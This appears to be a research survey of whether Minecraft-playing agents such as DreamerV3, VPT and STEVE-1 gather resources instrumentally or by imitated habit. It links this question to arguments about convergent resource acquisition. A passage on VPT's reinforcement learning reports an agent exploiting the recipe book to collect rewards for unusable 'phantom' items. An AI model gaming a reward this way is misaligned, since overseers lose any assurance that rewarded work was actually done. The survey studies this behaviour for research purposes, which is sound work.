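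This kind of gathering is still worthwhile under discounting because the reward comes soon. Suppose the agent has used its first log for planks and sticks, and each further log takes 100 steps to get. The second log earns no reward itself, but it lets the agent make a crafting table, and the point for that, 100 steps away, is worth 0.74 now. The third log lets it make a wooden pickaxe, for a point worth 0.55 now. Together, the two unrewarded logs are worth about 1.3 points. Training reinforces chopping them because of what the agent can make with them, so the habit is instrumental in origin.

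Alternatively, the network might have learned to chop trees for the first log's reward and simply keep chopping whenever it faces one. Its observations show that it has already had a log, so it has the information it needs to stop. It also has a reason to stop, because the steep discounting that makes the diamond nearly worthless also penalizes delay. Ten seconds of needless chopping reduces the value of every later milestone by 45 percent. A well-trained agent should therefore collect about as much wood as the next few items require, while an agent chopping out of habit would collect more. Counts of logs per episode could show which of these DreamerV3 does, but the published success rates record only whether an agent got each item.

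The rare episodes in which the agent gets a diamond offer another test. MineRL's original environment ended an episode when the agent broke diamond ore, but Hafner and colleagues removed that rule, so the agent may have several minutes left after its first diamond. By then it has earned all twelve points, and only the tiny rewards for health remain. According to the project page, the agent has no incentive to pick up a second diamond. If it kept mining anyway, that would show a standing tendency to acquire resources, at least in that situation.

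The logs and cobblestone that earned no reward are good evidence that a reinforcement learner can learn to gather items for what they lead to, over periods of seconds or perhaps a minute. They are weak evidence about convergence, because DreamerV3 had the same twelve rewards in every Minecraft episode. No one gave it a different goal, such as finding a cave, to see whether it would still gather wood.

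### Dreamer 4 and its list of prompts

Dreamer 4 learned to get diamonds without playing the game during training. Its developers first trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recordings that OpenAI had collected from paid players for VPT. They then trained the agent to imitate the players' actions when given one of 20 task labels, such as "mine log" or "craft furnace". Finally, they used reinforcement learning inside the world model, rewarding the agent for completing the task it was given.

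The discount factor is again 0.997, but the agent does not have to learn that gathering wood eventually helps it get diamonds, because the researchers give it a fixed list of 25 prompts to follow in order when it plays. The first prompts are for 10 logs and 20 planks, followed by a crafting table, sticks and a wooden pickaxe. Later prompts are for 3 cobblestone, then 3 iron ore and 8 more cobblestone, and the last is for an unlimited number of diamonds.

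The quantities of stone and ore are exactly what the recipes require, but 10 logs is about three times the minimum. One reason is that the agent is told to make three crafting tables instead of carrying one along. Even so, everything on the list takes only about six logs under the ordinary recipes, including wood for fuel. The researchers added the other four as a margin, so Dreamer 4 collecting ten logs isn't evidence that it tends to stockpile wood.

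The researchers also tested versions of the agent without the prompts and without reinforcement learning, over 1,000 episodes of up to an hour each. All three versions in this table use the same kind of world model:

| | Imitation, no prompts | Imitation with prompts | Dreamer 4 (prompts and reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got a log | 92.6% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 77.3% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
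| Stone pickaxe | 38.4% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Average time to first log | 5.4 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 0.9 minutes |

The agent without prompts had no stated goal, but it still got a log in 93 percent of episodes and usually made a wooden pickaxe. It had learned from recordings of players completing one of the 20 tasks, all of which involve mining, crafting or using tools, so imitation can explain its gathering. Prompts made it find wood sooner and made a large difference to every later step, starting with the stone pickaxe. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate for iron pickaxes and produced the only diamonds, in about seven episodes. It did not make the agent any more likely to get a log, so reward explains very little of how Dreamer 4 gets its first log, although it explains DreamerV3's well.

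### Rewards for several logs, up to a limit

In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) reward more than one unit of each material, up to a limit. They trained three vision-language models, called the Logger, the Miner and the Smith, to share control of one Minecraft player and make an iron pickaxe. Each model bids at every turn, and the highest bidder writes a short instruction that a separate program carries out for two seconds of play. An episode lasts 120 turns, or four minutes.

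A log earns 1 point, for at most four logs per episode. Cobblestone and iron ore earn 4 points each for the first three units, and iron ingots earn 10 each for the first three. The iron pickaxe earns 30. With the rewards for planks, sticks, tools, the furnace and the crafting table, the maximum is 140 points. The limits leave much less unpaid gathering than in DreamerV3's case:

| Material | Needed for an iron pickaxe | Units that earned a reward, DreamerV3 | Units that earned a reward, Xu and colleagues |
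|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 3 or 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Unpaid units on the cheapest route | | 14 or 15 | 8 |

An agent that chops four logs under these rules may do so only because each log earns a reward. The eight units that earn no reward are all cobblestone, the number a furnace requires. The task description also prompts the gathering, because it gives the recipes and lists the steps in order, starting with "Chop trees for logs".

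A player that wastes wood may still need a fifth or sixth log, even though those logs earn no points. Xu and colleagues print an example prompt from turn 102 of an episode, in which the player has chopped five logs and has a stone pickaxe and a furnace, but only one plank, which is not enough to make sticks. It needs sticks to make an iron pickaxe, so it has to gather more wood without earning points for it. Situations like this would be useful for testing whether the models gather wood because they need it or because it earns points.

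Here too, little of the reward for an iron pickaxe reaches the earlier step of gathering wood. The model that acts passes a share of its reward, proportional to its bid, to whichever model acted before it, and this replaces a fixed discount factor. The highest bid the prompt offers is 0.8, so an action receives at most 1.2 percent of a reward that comes 20 turns (40 seconds) later. Xu and colleagues compared the swarm with a single model that had a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, which preserves 36 percent over the same period. In new worlds, the swarm averaged 41.5 of the 140 points and the single model averaged 20.3.

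After training on the iron pickaxe, both systems trained on two other products, torches and stone bricks. With the same amount of further computation, the swarm reached about 35 points on torches and 38 on stone bricks, while the single model reached 17 and 19. Making either product from an empty inventory starts with wood, so having practiced gathering it for the pickaxe may have helped. Both systems had that practice, so the comparison shows that the swarm adapts faster, but not how much earlier gathering helps with a new goal. Measuring that would require a swarm that had not trained on the pickaxe.

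Training on the rewards also made the models concentrate less on wood. When they had learned only from demonstrations, the Logger still took about 80 percent of the turns at the end of an episode. After reward training, its share was about 45 percent, and the Miner's had risen from about 10 percent to 40. This is consistent with reward training having weakened a habit of going after wood regardless of need. However, the shares measure turns rather than logs collected, and in some episodes the Logger may still have been looking for a tree.

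## Gathering copied from human play

Dreamer 4 learned to find wood mostly by imitating recordings that OpenAI had paid people to make for an earlier project, VPT. OpenAI used the recordings mainly to work out which keys people were pressing in a much larger collection of online videos. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues then trained an agent to press the same keys (*Video PreTraining (VPT)*, 2022). The agent had no reward or goal in its first stage of training, so any gathering it did then came from imitating people.

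### From video to actions

Behavioral cloning requires a record of players' actions, but a video shows only the results. A viewer sees a tree lose a log but not which mouse button the player held. Baker and colleagues therefore paid contractors $20 an hour to play while software logged every key press and mouse movement. The contractors were first told just to play survival mode "like you normally would". Later tasks included collecting as much wood as possible.

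They trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the player's action at each frame of a video, on 1,962 hours of this play. This is easier than predicting what a player will do, because the network can also use later frames. For example, if the inventory opens in the next frame, the player must have just pressed the inventory key. On recordings held back for testing, the network identified key presses with 90.6 percent accuracy.

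The researchers used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video. They then trained a second network, the foundation model, to predict the labeled actions:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{t} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the inferred action at frame $t$, and $o_1,\dots,o_t$ are the frames up to that point. Training raises the probability that the policy $\pi_\theta$ assigns to the player's next action. The formula has no term for items or success, so the policy is trained to imitate a player who wanders into a ravine just as much as one who finds diamonds.

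It has no term for goals either, although the players had them. If $g$ is the player's goal, a perfect imitator would act like this:

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t}) = \sum_g p(g \mid o_{\le t})\; p(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, g)$$

The imitator's chance of taking an action is an average of the chances for players with different goals, weighted by how likely each goal is given the video so far. Suppose 60 percent of players who come to a tree want tools, and 90 percent of them chop it down. The other 40 percent are sightseeing, and 10 percent of them chop it down. The imitator will chop 58 percent of the time without having either goal. Once it has a few logs, its recent frames look like those of a player making tools, so the weights shift and it becomes more likely to make planks, which can look from the outside like pursuing a plan.

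### Choosing the videos

Baker and colleagues found their videos with search terms such as "minecraft survival for beginners", "how to play minecraft" and "minecraft survival let's play episode 1". Such videos probably often show the first morning of a game, when players punch trees. The researchers dropped videos with words such as "multiplayer" or "timelapse" in the title or description, which left about 270,000 hours.

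Paid workers then sorted 8,800 images, and a classifier trained on their answers kept only survival footage without channel logos or pictures of the player's face. The workers recognized survival mode by the health and hunger bars and rejected images from creative mode, so the filter removed footage of players who had no need to gather.

The filtering may have affected the agent's gathering less than one might expect, because the health bar also appears in the policy's input. A model trained on both modes could therefore learn to gather in one and not in the other. Baker and colleagues thought a large enough model trained on unfiltered video would probably still play well in survival mode, and they filtered mainly to save computation.

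The researchers also removed frames in which the player did nothing. Doing nothing makes up 35 percent of human actions, since people wait for things to finish or go to get a glass of water. Trained on these frames, early versions of the agent were often idle more than 95 percent of the time. Removing the frames generally increased crafting, so some of the agent's activity results from how the data was edited.

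### What the foundation model collected

The researchers ran the foundation model in 2,500 one-hour survival episodes. It chopped trees, made planks and sticks, and occasionally made a crafting table, but got no further along the tech tree. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the contractors made 5.44. Some contractors had instructions to start a new world every 30 minutes, which may have raised their rate.

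It also picked flowers and made dyes from them, ate berries and mushrooms, hunted animals, and took rare items from village chests. The flowers are the strongest sign of copying, because dyes are for coloring things and no tool requires them. An agent working backward from a pickaxe would have no reason to pick flowers, but an agent copying people who like them would.

The low crafting rate is harder to interpret, because it could reflect a lack of skill. VPT uses the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, so it has to hold the attack button for 60 steps in a row to get one log, and craft by moving a cursor through menus. A version with 71 million parameters, a seventh the size of the main model, crafted more and even made a few wooden tools, although it was worse at predicting the actions in the videos. Baker and colleagues suggest that the larger models relied on visual details of online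 videos that differ from the test version of the game.

### Copying different people

Baker and colleagues then trained the foundation model further on two narrower collections. One consisted of the first five minutes of videos whose descriptions included phrases such as "episode 1" or "from scratch". The other came from contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house from dirt, wood and sand. The table compares how much the resulting agents and the foundation model collected.

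| | Early-game videos | House building |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of footage | about 3,000 | about 420 |
| Logs | 4.3 times as many | 7 times |
| Planks | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times | 213 times |
| New items | none | wooden tools, cobblestone, stone tools |

Neither agent received a goal or a reward. The early-game agent collected over four times as much wood because it was trained on different clips, which were already part of the original 70,000 hours of video.

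The house builders' stone tools have a similar explanation. Many contractors spent their first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools before collecting blocks for the walls. Tools were a subgoal for the contractors because tools speed up building a house. The agent copied this opening, although no one told it to build a house.

The house-building agent also seems to have made more crafting tables than it needed. If the foundation model's 0.19 tables per hour is the baseline for the 213-fold increase, the agent made about 40 an hour, roughly seven times the contractors' rate in general play. A crafting table never wears out, so a player needs another only after losing the first or moving too far away. All the house-building recordings start in a new world and last at most 20 minutes, so an agent trained on them may keep repeating the opening because it has seen little else.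 In that case, imitation would be causing the excess acquisition, and a person who had a reason for making each table would probably stop much sooner.

### Adding rewards

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the agent had ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe. Baker and colleagues wrote the reward by working backward from the diamond pickaxe through the recipes. They added the three diamonds and two sticks it takes, then the iron pickaxe for mining the diamonds, and so on down to logs. They also added coal and torches, which human players find useful. The table groups the items by the total points each type can earn. Each unit earns an equal share of that total, so each of the 20 planks is worth a twentieth of a point.

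| Items and the number that earns points | Points for the full number |
|---|---|
| 8 logs; 20 planks; 16 sticks; 11 cobblestone; a crafting table; a furnace; a wooden pickaxe; a stone pickaxe | 1 for each entry |
| 5 coal; 16 torches | 2 for each entry |
| 3 iron ore; 3 iron ingots; an iron pickaxe | 4 for each entry |
| 3 diamonds; a diamond pickaxe (further ones earn points at the same rate) | 8 for each entry |

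An agent can earn 24 points before its first diamond. The researchers put no limit on the reward for diamonds because they wanted the agent to keep mining them, so if it does, that isn't evidence of a tendency it developed by itself. The discount factor of 0.999 per step reduces future rewards less than DreamerV3's does, but a diamond ten minutes away still keeps less than a thousandth of a percent of its value.

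Making everything on the list takes five logs, and the researchers rewarded up to eight in case the agent needed spares. The agent rarely collected the extra logs, despite the reward of an eighth of a point for each and any habit of chopping it had copied from human play. Discounting can explain this. Chopping a log takes at least 60 steps, and that delay reduces the value of all later rewards by about 6 percent. If those rewards are worth more than about two points, the agent does better to skip the extra log. With five logs, it can earn three points by making planks, sticks and a crafting table, so it usually has good reason to move on.

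The starting point made a very large difference to what the agent learned:

| Starting point | Furthest items it learned to get | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | Occasional sticks, from breaking leaves | almost 0 |
| Foundation model | Iron ore and furnaces | about 13 |
| Early-game model | Diamond pickaxe | 25 |

The agent that started from the early-game model made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20 percent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. Human players trying for a diamond pickaxe got these items in 57, 15 and 12 percent of episodes, respectively.

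The randomly initialized network never learned to collect logs reliably, although it was rewarded for them from the start. An agent that presses the attack button at random half of the time has a one in $2^{60}$ chance of holding it long enough to get a log, so it almost never receives the reward it is supposed to learn from. With the ordinary controls, the agent needed the habit of holding the button, copied from human play, to get its first log. DreamerV3 learned to chop trees from scratch, but in a version of the game where blocks break faster.

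The copied behavior also mattered much later in training. Baker and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained policy:

$$L = \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{pretrained}}, \pi_\theta)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The weight $\rho$ started at 0.2 and shrank at every iteration, to about 0.03 by the end. Without the penalty, the agent stalled after about 100,000 episodes and learned to get only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which the early-game model could already get. According to the researchers, while the agent was getting better at chopping, it forgot how to do things that had not yet earned it any reward, such as making a wooden pickaxe. The penalty preserved those human behaviors until the agent could earn rewards with them.

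### Reasons or habits

People chop trees because they need wood for something. An agent that copies them might learn that connection and gather only when wood would help, or it might learn only the routine of chopping trees. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) describes a similar distinction in animals between imitation, in which the animal reproduces the actions it was shown, and emulation, in which it attends to the goal and what is needed to reach it. In one experiment, primates that watched someone use tools to get a reward out of an opaque box copied all the movements, as they could not see which ones mattered.

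VPT may have learned some of the reasons behind the behavior it copied. Baker and colleagues point out that a cloned policy has to infer what a player intends, because the next action depends on it. A network that does this well would have to represent, in some form, that a person with planks and a crafting table probably wants to make a tool. The copied behavior can also be farsighted. An agent earns the cobblestone reward fastest by digging straight down and leaving the crafting table behind, but it then has no table for making the stone pickaxe. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), who include Jeff Clune of the VPT team, note that human players avoid this kind of mistake and that the pretrained policy often helps the agent avoid it too.

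An agent can keep its crafting table without knowing what the table is for. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) explains that behavioral cloning aims for a policy similar to the demonstrator's. Matching the probability of each action in each situation can lead to "causal confusion", in which the imitator relies on cues that accompany an action rather than on what caused it. An agent that knows what the table is for and one that doesn't would behave the same way in ordinary play, but differently when their goal differs from that of the people they copied.

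The foundation model doesn't take a goal as input, but Baker and colleagues trained a version that does. About 17,000 hours of their videos had captions of what the players were saying, such as that they were going to chop some trees. The researchers trained this version with the captions as an additional input, then gave it sentences of their own and ran it for 1,000 five-minute episodes with each.

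The agent collected significantly more oak logs when told "I'm going to chop wood" than with the other prompts, and prompts about seeds and dirt had similar effects. It traveled farther when told "I'm going to explore" or "I'm going to find water". Baker and colleagues suspect that it collected less wood when looking for water simply because there are no trees in water, though the result would also fit an agent that gathered wood only when it was useful. Prompts to gather flowers or hunt failed, and the researchers saw no evidence that a prompt to make a house led to more steps toward building one.

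In the most informative test, the researchers put the agent in front of a crafting window with various materials and told it what to make. The instruction had no significant effect. When the agent had the materials for a stone pickaxe and they asked for a wooden one, it often made the stone one anyway. They concluded that it was following what human players usually craft next with those materials. Its next step along the tech tree thus depended on its materials and hardly at all on the instruction, which favors habit as the explanation. The caption model was only weakly steerable in general, though, so it may have failed to interpret the request. STEVE-1, which is built on VPT, is more responsive and would make a better test.

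Dharna and colleagues describe another failure, from the reinforcement learning stage. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without having been crafted. The item is unusable, but the reward function counted it. The agent that started from the foundation model learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way, and then had no working table on which to make a pickaxe. People make a crafting table in order to use it, and an agent that had learned this from them would have had little reason to collect one that didn't work. According to Dharna and colleagues, the trick kept the agent from learning even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. The 2022 paper reports better results, including iron ore and furnaces, so the two accounts may describe different training runs.

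The agent that started from the early-game model did not take up phantom crafting. Dharna and colleagues hypothesize that it had a stronger habit of crafting properly, because nearly all its examples showed players doing so. They add that once an agent can often reach the later rewards, it gives up phantom crafting, since a fake table leads to a much lower total reward. On this account, the agent avoids fake tables at first out of habit and later because real ones lead to more reward. The later avoidance is instrumental, but the agent learned it from the rewards, not from the videos.

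The evidence therefore favors habit as the explanation for gathering in the imitation stages. These habits are so useful to a reinforcement learner because humans had reasons for them, but none of these tests shows that the imitator would drop a habit once the reason for it disappeared. Researchers have also looked for goals more directly, by examining VPT's network.

### Later agents trained on video

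Hafner and colleagues retested the early-game version of VPT, without reinforcement learning, when they developed Dreamer 4. It got sticks in 53 percent of hour-long episodes. It sometimes ended up with stone or iron, but by odd routes such as looting chests or picking up what an exploding monster had blasted loose. An imitator they trained directly on the contractors' recorded actions got further. It had far less footage than VPT, but like Dreamer 4 it imitated only sequences that accomplished one of the 20 tasks. As with the early-game clips, selecting what to copy mattered more than having a lot of it. (They put VPT's training data at 270,000 hours, which is the total before Baker and colleagues filtered the footage.)

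*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Mirror, an agent made of two models, only one of which copies human play. That model, a video planner trained on 2,946 hours of the VPT recordings, generates the next moments of video as they would look if a skilled person were playing. The second model works out which keys would make that happen. It learns this from scratch by trying actions and seeing what they do, with no rewards and no record of human key presses. After about 140 hours of play, Mirror made a stone pickaxe in 72.7 percent of episodes and an iron one in 15.6 percent. DreamerV3, which had rewards and easier controls, made an iron pickaxe in 1.7 percent after the same amount of play. When the second model was trained on human key presses instead, Mirror found diamonds in 5.5 percent of episodes, compared with 0.7 percent for Dreamer 4.

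This is a kind of emulation, since Mirror aims for the result in the video and finds its own way to produce it. On two Atari games, Ryu and colleagues had it follow an expert program that kept pressing the fire button when no shot would come out. Mirror left out many of the useless presses and scored 10 and 25 percent higher than the expert. But it emulates from one moment to the next, and the larger goal still has to come from outside it. In the diamond task, a hand-written program checks the player's inventory and health and tells the planner which item to go for, starting with wood. The model that presses the keys is not given the name of the item. Mirror shows that an agent can learn how to gather from video with very little help, but the researchers decided that it should gather wood first.

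On shorter tasks, footage alone can determine the agent's goal. When Ryu and colleagues trained the planner further on recordings of people looking for caves, Mirror found a cave in 82 percent of attempts without any list of subgoals. With recordings of people making waterfalls, it made one in 36 percent of attempts.

Pan, from the company Pantograph, learned from about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video, seven times as much as VPT. Alex, one of the company's founders, wrote in a forum discussion that Pan learned to fight monsters, build walls and explore to find things it had been shown in an image. Unlike VPT's foundation model, Pan takes a goal as an input, so a user can ask it for something other than the usual next step.

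## Policies that receive their goal as an input

DreamerV3 always trained for the same twelve rewards, and VPT's foundation model had no goal, so neither can be used to test whether an agent would gather less if given a different goal. That test requires an agent that accepts different goals. Researchers can then run it several times in the same world, changing only the goal, and compare how many logs it collects.

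Such an agent has a goal-conditioned policy, which chooses each action from what it has observed so far and from the current goal $g$:

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, g)$$

The goal reaches the network as a list of numbers. The simplest kind is a one-hot code, which is all zeros except for a single 1 whose position identifies the goal. The codes for an iron shovel and a stone shovel are therefore no more alike than the codes for any other two goals. The list can also be an embedding, which another network computes from a phrase, an image or a video, and similar goals get similar embeddings.

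Software can score some goals by checking the inventory, but a person or a second model has to judge the video for others, such as finding the ocean. Training must also connect the goal to the agent's behavior, or the policy will learn to ignore the goal. Reinforcement learning can do this by rewarding the agent only for the current goal, and imitation learning can do it by labeling each recording with something the player went on to achieve.

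An agent that starts with nothing has to get wood before it can make an iron pickaxe. A policy whose goal is the pickaxe may pursue wood on its own. Otherwise, a person, a curriculum or a planning program has to give it wood as its current goal.

### One agent and 107 items

In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained an agent to obtain any of 107 items on request, from dirt to a diamond sword. The policy received the requested item as a one-hot code. The agent had five minutes to get the item and earned one point for success. It then received another goal in the same world and kept what it was carrying. When a new world began, it had a 50 percent chance of keeping its old inventory. Crafting an item took a single action.

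Without wood, a player who starts with nothing and finds no loot can obtain only about six of the items, including dirt, gravel and saplings. The convergence of a log, the share of goals it helps with, is therefore about 94 percent on this list. An agent that always gathered wood first would rarely be much worse off.

The researchers compared several ways of training the agent, and counted an item as learned if the agent got it in more than 5 percent of attempts:

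| Training method | Items learned |
|---|---|
| Random goals, reward only for the current goal | 17 |
| Random goals, plus a bonus for obtaining any listed item | 43 |
| Random goals, plus a bonus only for items not yet learned | about 70 |
| Goals chosen by learning progress, plus the same bonus | 82 |

With the first method, the agent earned a point for a log only when it had been asked for one. The 17 items nevertheless included several wooden tools, so the agent must sometimes have used wood it had earned no points for collecting. This is only modest evidence of instrumental gathering, because a success rate just above 5 percent could come partly from wood left over from an earlier goal.

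The bonus in the second method rewarded the agent for collecting the first few units of every listed item in each episode, whatever its current goal, and halved with each further unit. This in effect trained a standing tendency to acquire items. Kanitscheider and colleagues found that the bonus helped the agent explore but could also distract it, since collecting easy items sometimes earned more reward than pursuing the hard one it had been asked for.

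The researchers therefore dropped an item from the bonus once the agent could get it in more than 10 percent of attempts, and restored it if the success rate fell again. Once dropped, logs and planks brought no reward unless they were the goal. An agent that lacked the materials for any item still on the bonus list had to gather them first, without reward. This gathering is instrumental, but it may not serve the agent's assigned goal. The bonus for a new iron item was available even when the goal was a sapling, so an agent told to get a sapling might still have good reason to chop trees for the iron item. According to the researchers, the agent first learned to get a new item regardless of its goal, and only later learned to get it on request.

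In the last method, a curriculum chose the goals. It kept two running averages of the agent's success rate for each item, a fast one and a slow one, and measured learning progress as the difference between them:

$$LP = \big|f(p_{\text{fast}}) - f(p_{\text{slow}})\big|, \qquad f(p) = \frac{0.9\,p}{p + 0.1\,(1-2p)}$$

The function $f$ gives more weight to changes at low success rates. Going from 10 to 20 percent counts about eight times as much as going from 60 to 70. Roughly 90 percent of the goals came from the fifth of the items with the most progress. Because the formula ignores the direction of a change, the curriculum also returned to items the agent was forgetting. With a version that tracked only improvement, the agent went through cycles in which practice on the surface made it forget most of what it could do underground.

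When asked for an iron shovel, the trained agent gathered the intermediate items without being given a list of steps. But it had already practiced most of those items as separate goals, and the curriculum had moved it on to harder ones as it improved. Its goals were one-hot codes, which gave it no way to work out what an unfamiliar goal required. Kanitscheider and colleagues warn that such an agent may respond to an unfamiliar goal by behaving randomly instead of falling back on a related skill.

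The setup also gives the agent a reason to stockpile. It isn't told its next goal in advance, it keeps what it has, and 94 percent of the possible goals require wood. With its discount factor of 0.999, a reward five minutes away keeps 22 percent of its value, whereas with DreamerV3's it keeps almost none. Gathering a few spare logs could therefore be worth the time before the episode ends. This is close to Omohundro's argument for acquiring resources, but here the argument holds because of the list of goals. Success rates can't show whether the agent did stockpile; that would require counting the logs it held when asked for dirt.

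### Goals that come with their tools

Fan and colleagues gave each policy an embedding of a written goal as an input, and each policy learned four tasks. The reward came from MineCLIP, their model for matching video clips to phrases. The table shows what the agent held at the start of each task and how often it succeeded when trained with the version of MineCLIP that accounts for frame order.

| Goal | Equipment supplied | Success rate |
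|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | Empty bucket | 64.5% |
| Hunt a cow | Diamond sword | 83.5% |
| Shear a sheep | Shears | 12.1% |
| Hunt a sheep | Diamond sword | 8.1% |
| Fight a spider | Diamond sword, shield, full diamond armor | 80.5% |
| Fight a zombie | Same | 47.3% |
| Fight a zombie pigman | Same | 1.6% |
| Fight an enderman | Same | 0% |
| Find a Nether portal | None needed | 37.4% |
| Find an ocean | None needed | 33.4% |
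| Dig a hole | Iron shovel | 91.6% |
| Put carpets on a floor | Carpets | 97.6% |

Because of the equipment, as in MineDojo's easiest wool task, none of the twelve goals requires gathering anything except milk or wool when that is the goal itself.

The agents also could not have made much use of wood, because Fan and colleagues cut the controls to 89 choices: 81 camera movements, six ways of moving, "use" and "attack". An agent could break a log but had no action for crafting.

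The reward doesn't favor preparation either. In its basic form it is

$$r = \max\!\left(P_G - \frac{1}{N},\, 0\right)$$

where $P_G$ is the probability MineCLIP assigns to the goal phrase when it compares $N$ phrases. With ten phrases, a probability of 0.6 earns 0.5 points, and anything at or below chance earns nothing. A clip of someone chopping a tree looks nothing like milking a cow, so it should earn little or nothing. When agents looking for a Nether portal learned to stare at it from a distance, the researchers switched to rewarding the increase in $P_G$ from one step to the next. The discount factor was also only 0.99, which leaves little reason to work toward a distant reward.

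Wood is useless to these agents, so if they leave trees alone, that is not evidence against convergence. They are in much the same position as a player in creative mode. Their range of goals is also narrow. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster et al., 2023) reports that, without further reinforcement learning, the policies did not generalize beyond the tasks they were trained on.

### STEVE-1 and goals as video clips

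STEVE-1, built by Lifshitz and colleagues, is a version of VPT that takes a goal as input. Adapting VPT in this way cost only $60 of computing. The goal is MineCLIP's embedding of a 16-frame clip, less than a second of play, that shows what success looks like. STEVE-1 has the full mouse and keyboard controls, so it can gather and craft.

The training data was about a month of play, partly from OpenAI's contractors and partly from VPT agents. Most of it had no description of what the player was trying to do, so the researchers used hindsight relabeling. They picked a random later moment in a recording, treated it as the goal of the frames leading up to it, and then picked another moment further on. If the player was digging dirt at the chosen moment, the preceding frames became an example of how to reach that goal. The policy learned to predict the player's actions as VPT does, but with the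 goal $z$ as an additional input.

STEVE-1 accepts written instructions through a second, small network that converts a text embedding into the kind of video embedding the policy takes as input. Lifshitz and colleagues trained this network on 2,000 instructions they had matched to clips by hand, plus 8,000 written by a language model.

Even so, the policy often ignored its goal and did what VPT would have done anyway. The researchers corrected this with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. They computed the policy's scores for each action twice, once with the goal, $f(o,z)$, and once without it, $f(o)$, and combined them:

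$$(1+\lambda)\,f(o,z) - \lambda\,f(o) \;=\; f(o) + (1+\lambda)\big[f(o,z) - f(o)\big]$$

As the right-hand side shows, guidance with $\lambda = 6$ multiplies the difference the goal makes by seven. STEVE-1 performed best with $\lambda$ between 5 and 7. When asked for wood, it collected 15 times as much with guidance as without.

However, guidance may reduce convergent gathering. If people chop trees before doing most things, a policy that imitates them will tend to chop trees whatever its goal, so its scores for chopping with and without the goal will be similar. Guidance will instead boost the actions that are more specific to the goal. This makes STEVE-1 better at following instructions, but it may also make it less likely to gather the resources it needs first.

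STEVE-1 does well on short tasks. Given the relevant instruction, it collected 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood as the early-game VPT agent did with no instruction. Lifshitz and colleagues report that it reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks, though they had to break two of the 13 into steps.

STEVE-1 almost never succeeded when researchers asked it directly to build a tower or make planks. When they asked it to get dirt and then build a tower, it built one in 50 percent of attempts. When they asked it to get logs and then make planks, it made planks in 70 percent. Planks are only one step from logs, but a person still had to tell STEVE-1 to get the logs first.

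The training method may explain this. If a short relabeled stretch of play ends with planks, the player probably had the logs when it began. The policy then learns to turn logs into planks, but trains on few examples that start with an empty inventory.

In one partial exception, STEVE-1 sometimes gathered logs and built a small tower after enough training, when asked only for the tower. Lifshitz and colleagues attribute this to the goal clip, which showed a tower made of logs. The policy may have inferred that a log tower requires logs, or it may have gone to the nearest thing that looked like the clip. They could check by giving the policy a clip of a dirt tower and seeing whether it collected dirt instead.

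STEVE-1 also has no input for how much material a task requires. It collected about 9 blocks on average when prompted with "get dirt", and about 27 with a longer prompt that repeated the request in several forms, including "gather a ton of dirt". In the planks test, it kept collecting logs until the researchers switched prompts after a fixed number of steps, so the number of logs depended largely on when they switched.

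### Goal-following agents since 2025

Newer agents of this kind start from vision-language models, whose training data already includes text about Minecraft. Further training to output key presses and mouse movements turns them into vision-language-action models. Given a distant goal, such a model could in principle use a recipe from its earlier training and gather the wood it needs without a separate instruction.

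*JARVIS-VLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model of this type extra training on Minecraft facts before teaching it to act. The material included about 277,000 question-and-answer entries, some about what players can make from dark oak planks. On a short quiz with questions such as what the ingredients of a jukebox are, the model's score rose from 17 percent to 71 percent. The finished agent follows more than 1,000 instructions. In tests it succeeded at 88 percent of mining tasks, 95 percent of killing tasks, 77 percent of crafting tasks and 70 percent of smelting tasks, compared with 54, 38, 57 and 33 percent for STEVE-1.

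However, these tasks are "atomic": each covers a single step. The mining tasks specify both the tool and the target, such as iron ore with a stone pickaxe or obsidian with a diamond one. Most of the work of getting obsidian is getting the diamond pickaxe, which isn't part of the task. The agent has learned many recipes, but these tests give it no chance to plan with them. When Li and colleagues tested each kind of extra training separately, practice at locating objects on the screen improved play more than practice with facts did, as one would expect if the tasks mainly test perception and control.

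Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OpenHA*, took a step toward explicit planning. Their model writes down an intermediate action before it presses any keys. Told to chop a tree, for example, it first writes that it will approach a tree at certain coordinates on the screen. They tested it on more than 800 tasks that they had designed and checked by hand, and retested older agents on the same tasks:

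| Success rate | Moving and interacting in the world | Crafting and smelting in menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 | 8.0% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 30.0% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| OpenHA | 30.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% |

STEVE-1's low scores here suggest its earlier results depended a good deal on which tasks its developers chose. Wang and colleagues blame the narrow range of tasks that researchers used to train and test such agents.

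OpenHA's written step covers only the next movement or the next object to click on, not what the goal will require later. Its tasks took about 300 game steps on average, or 15 seconds at normal speed, which leaves little time for collecting materials. For an item far along the tool progression, someone else would still have to break the goal into tasks of this size.

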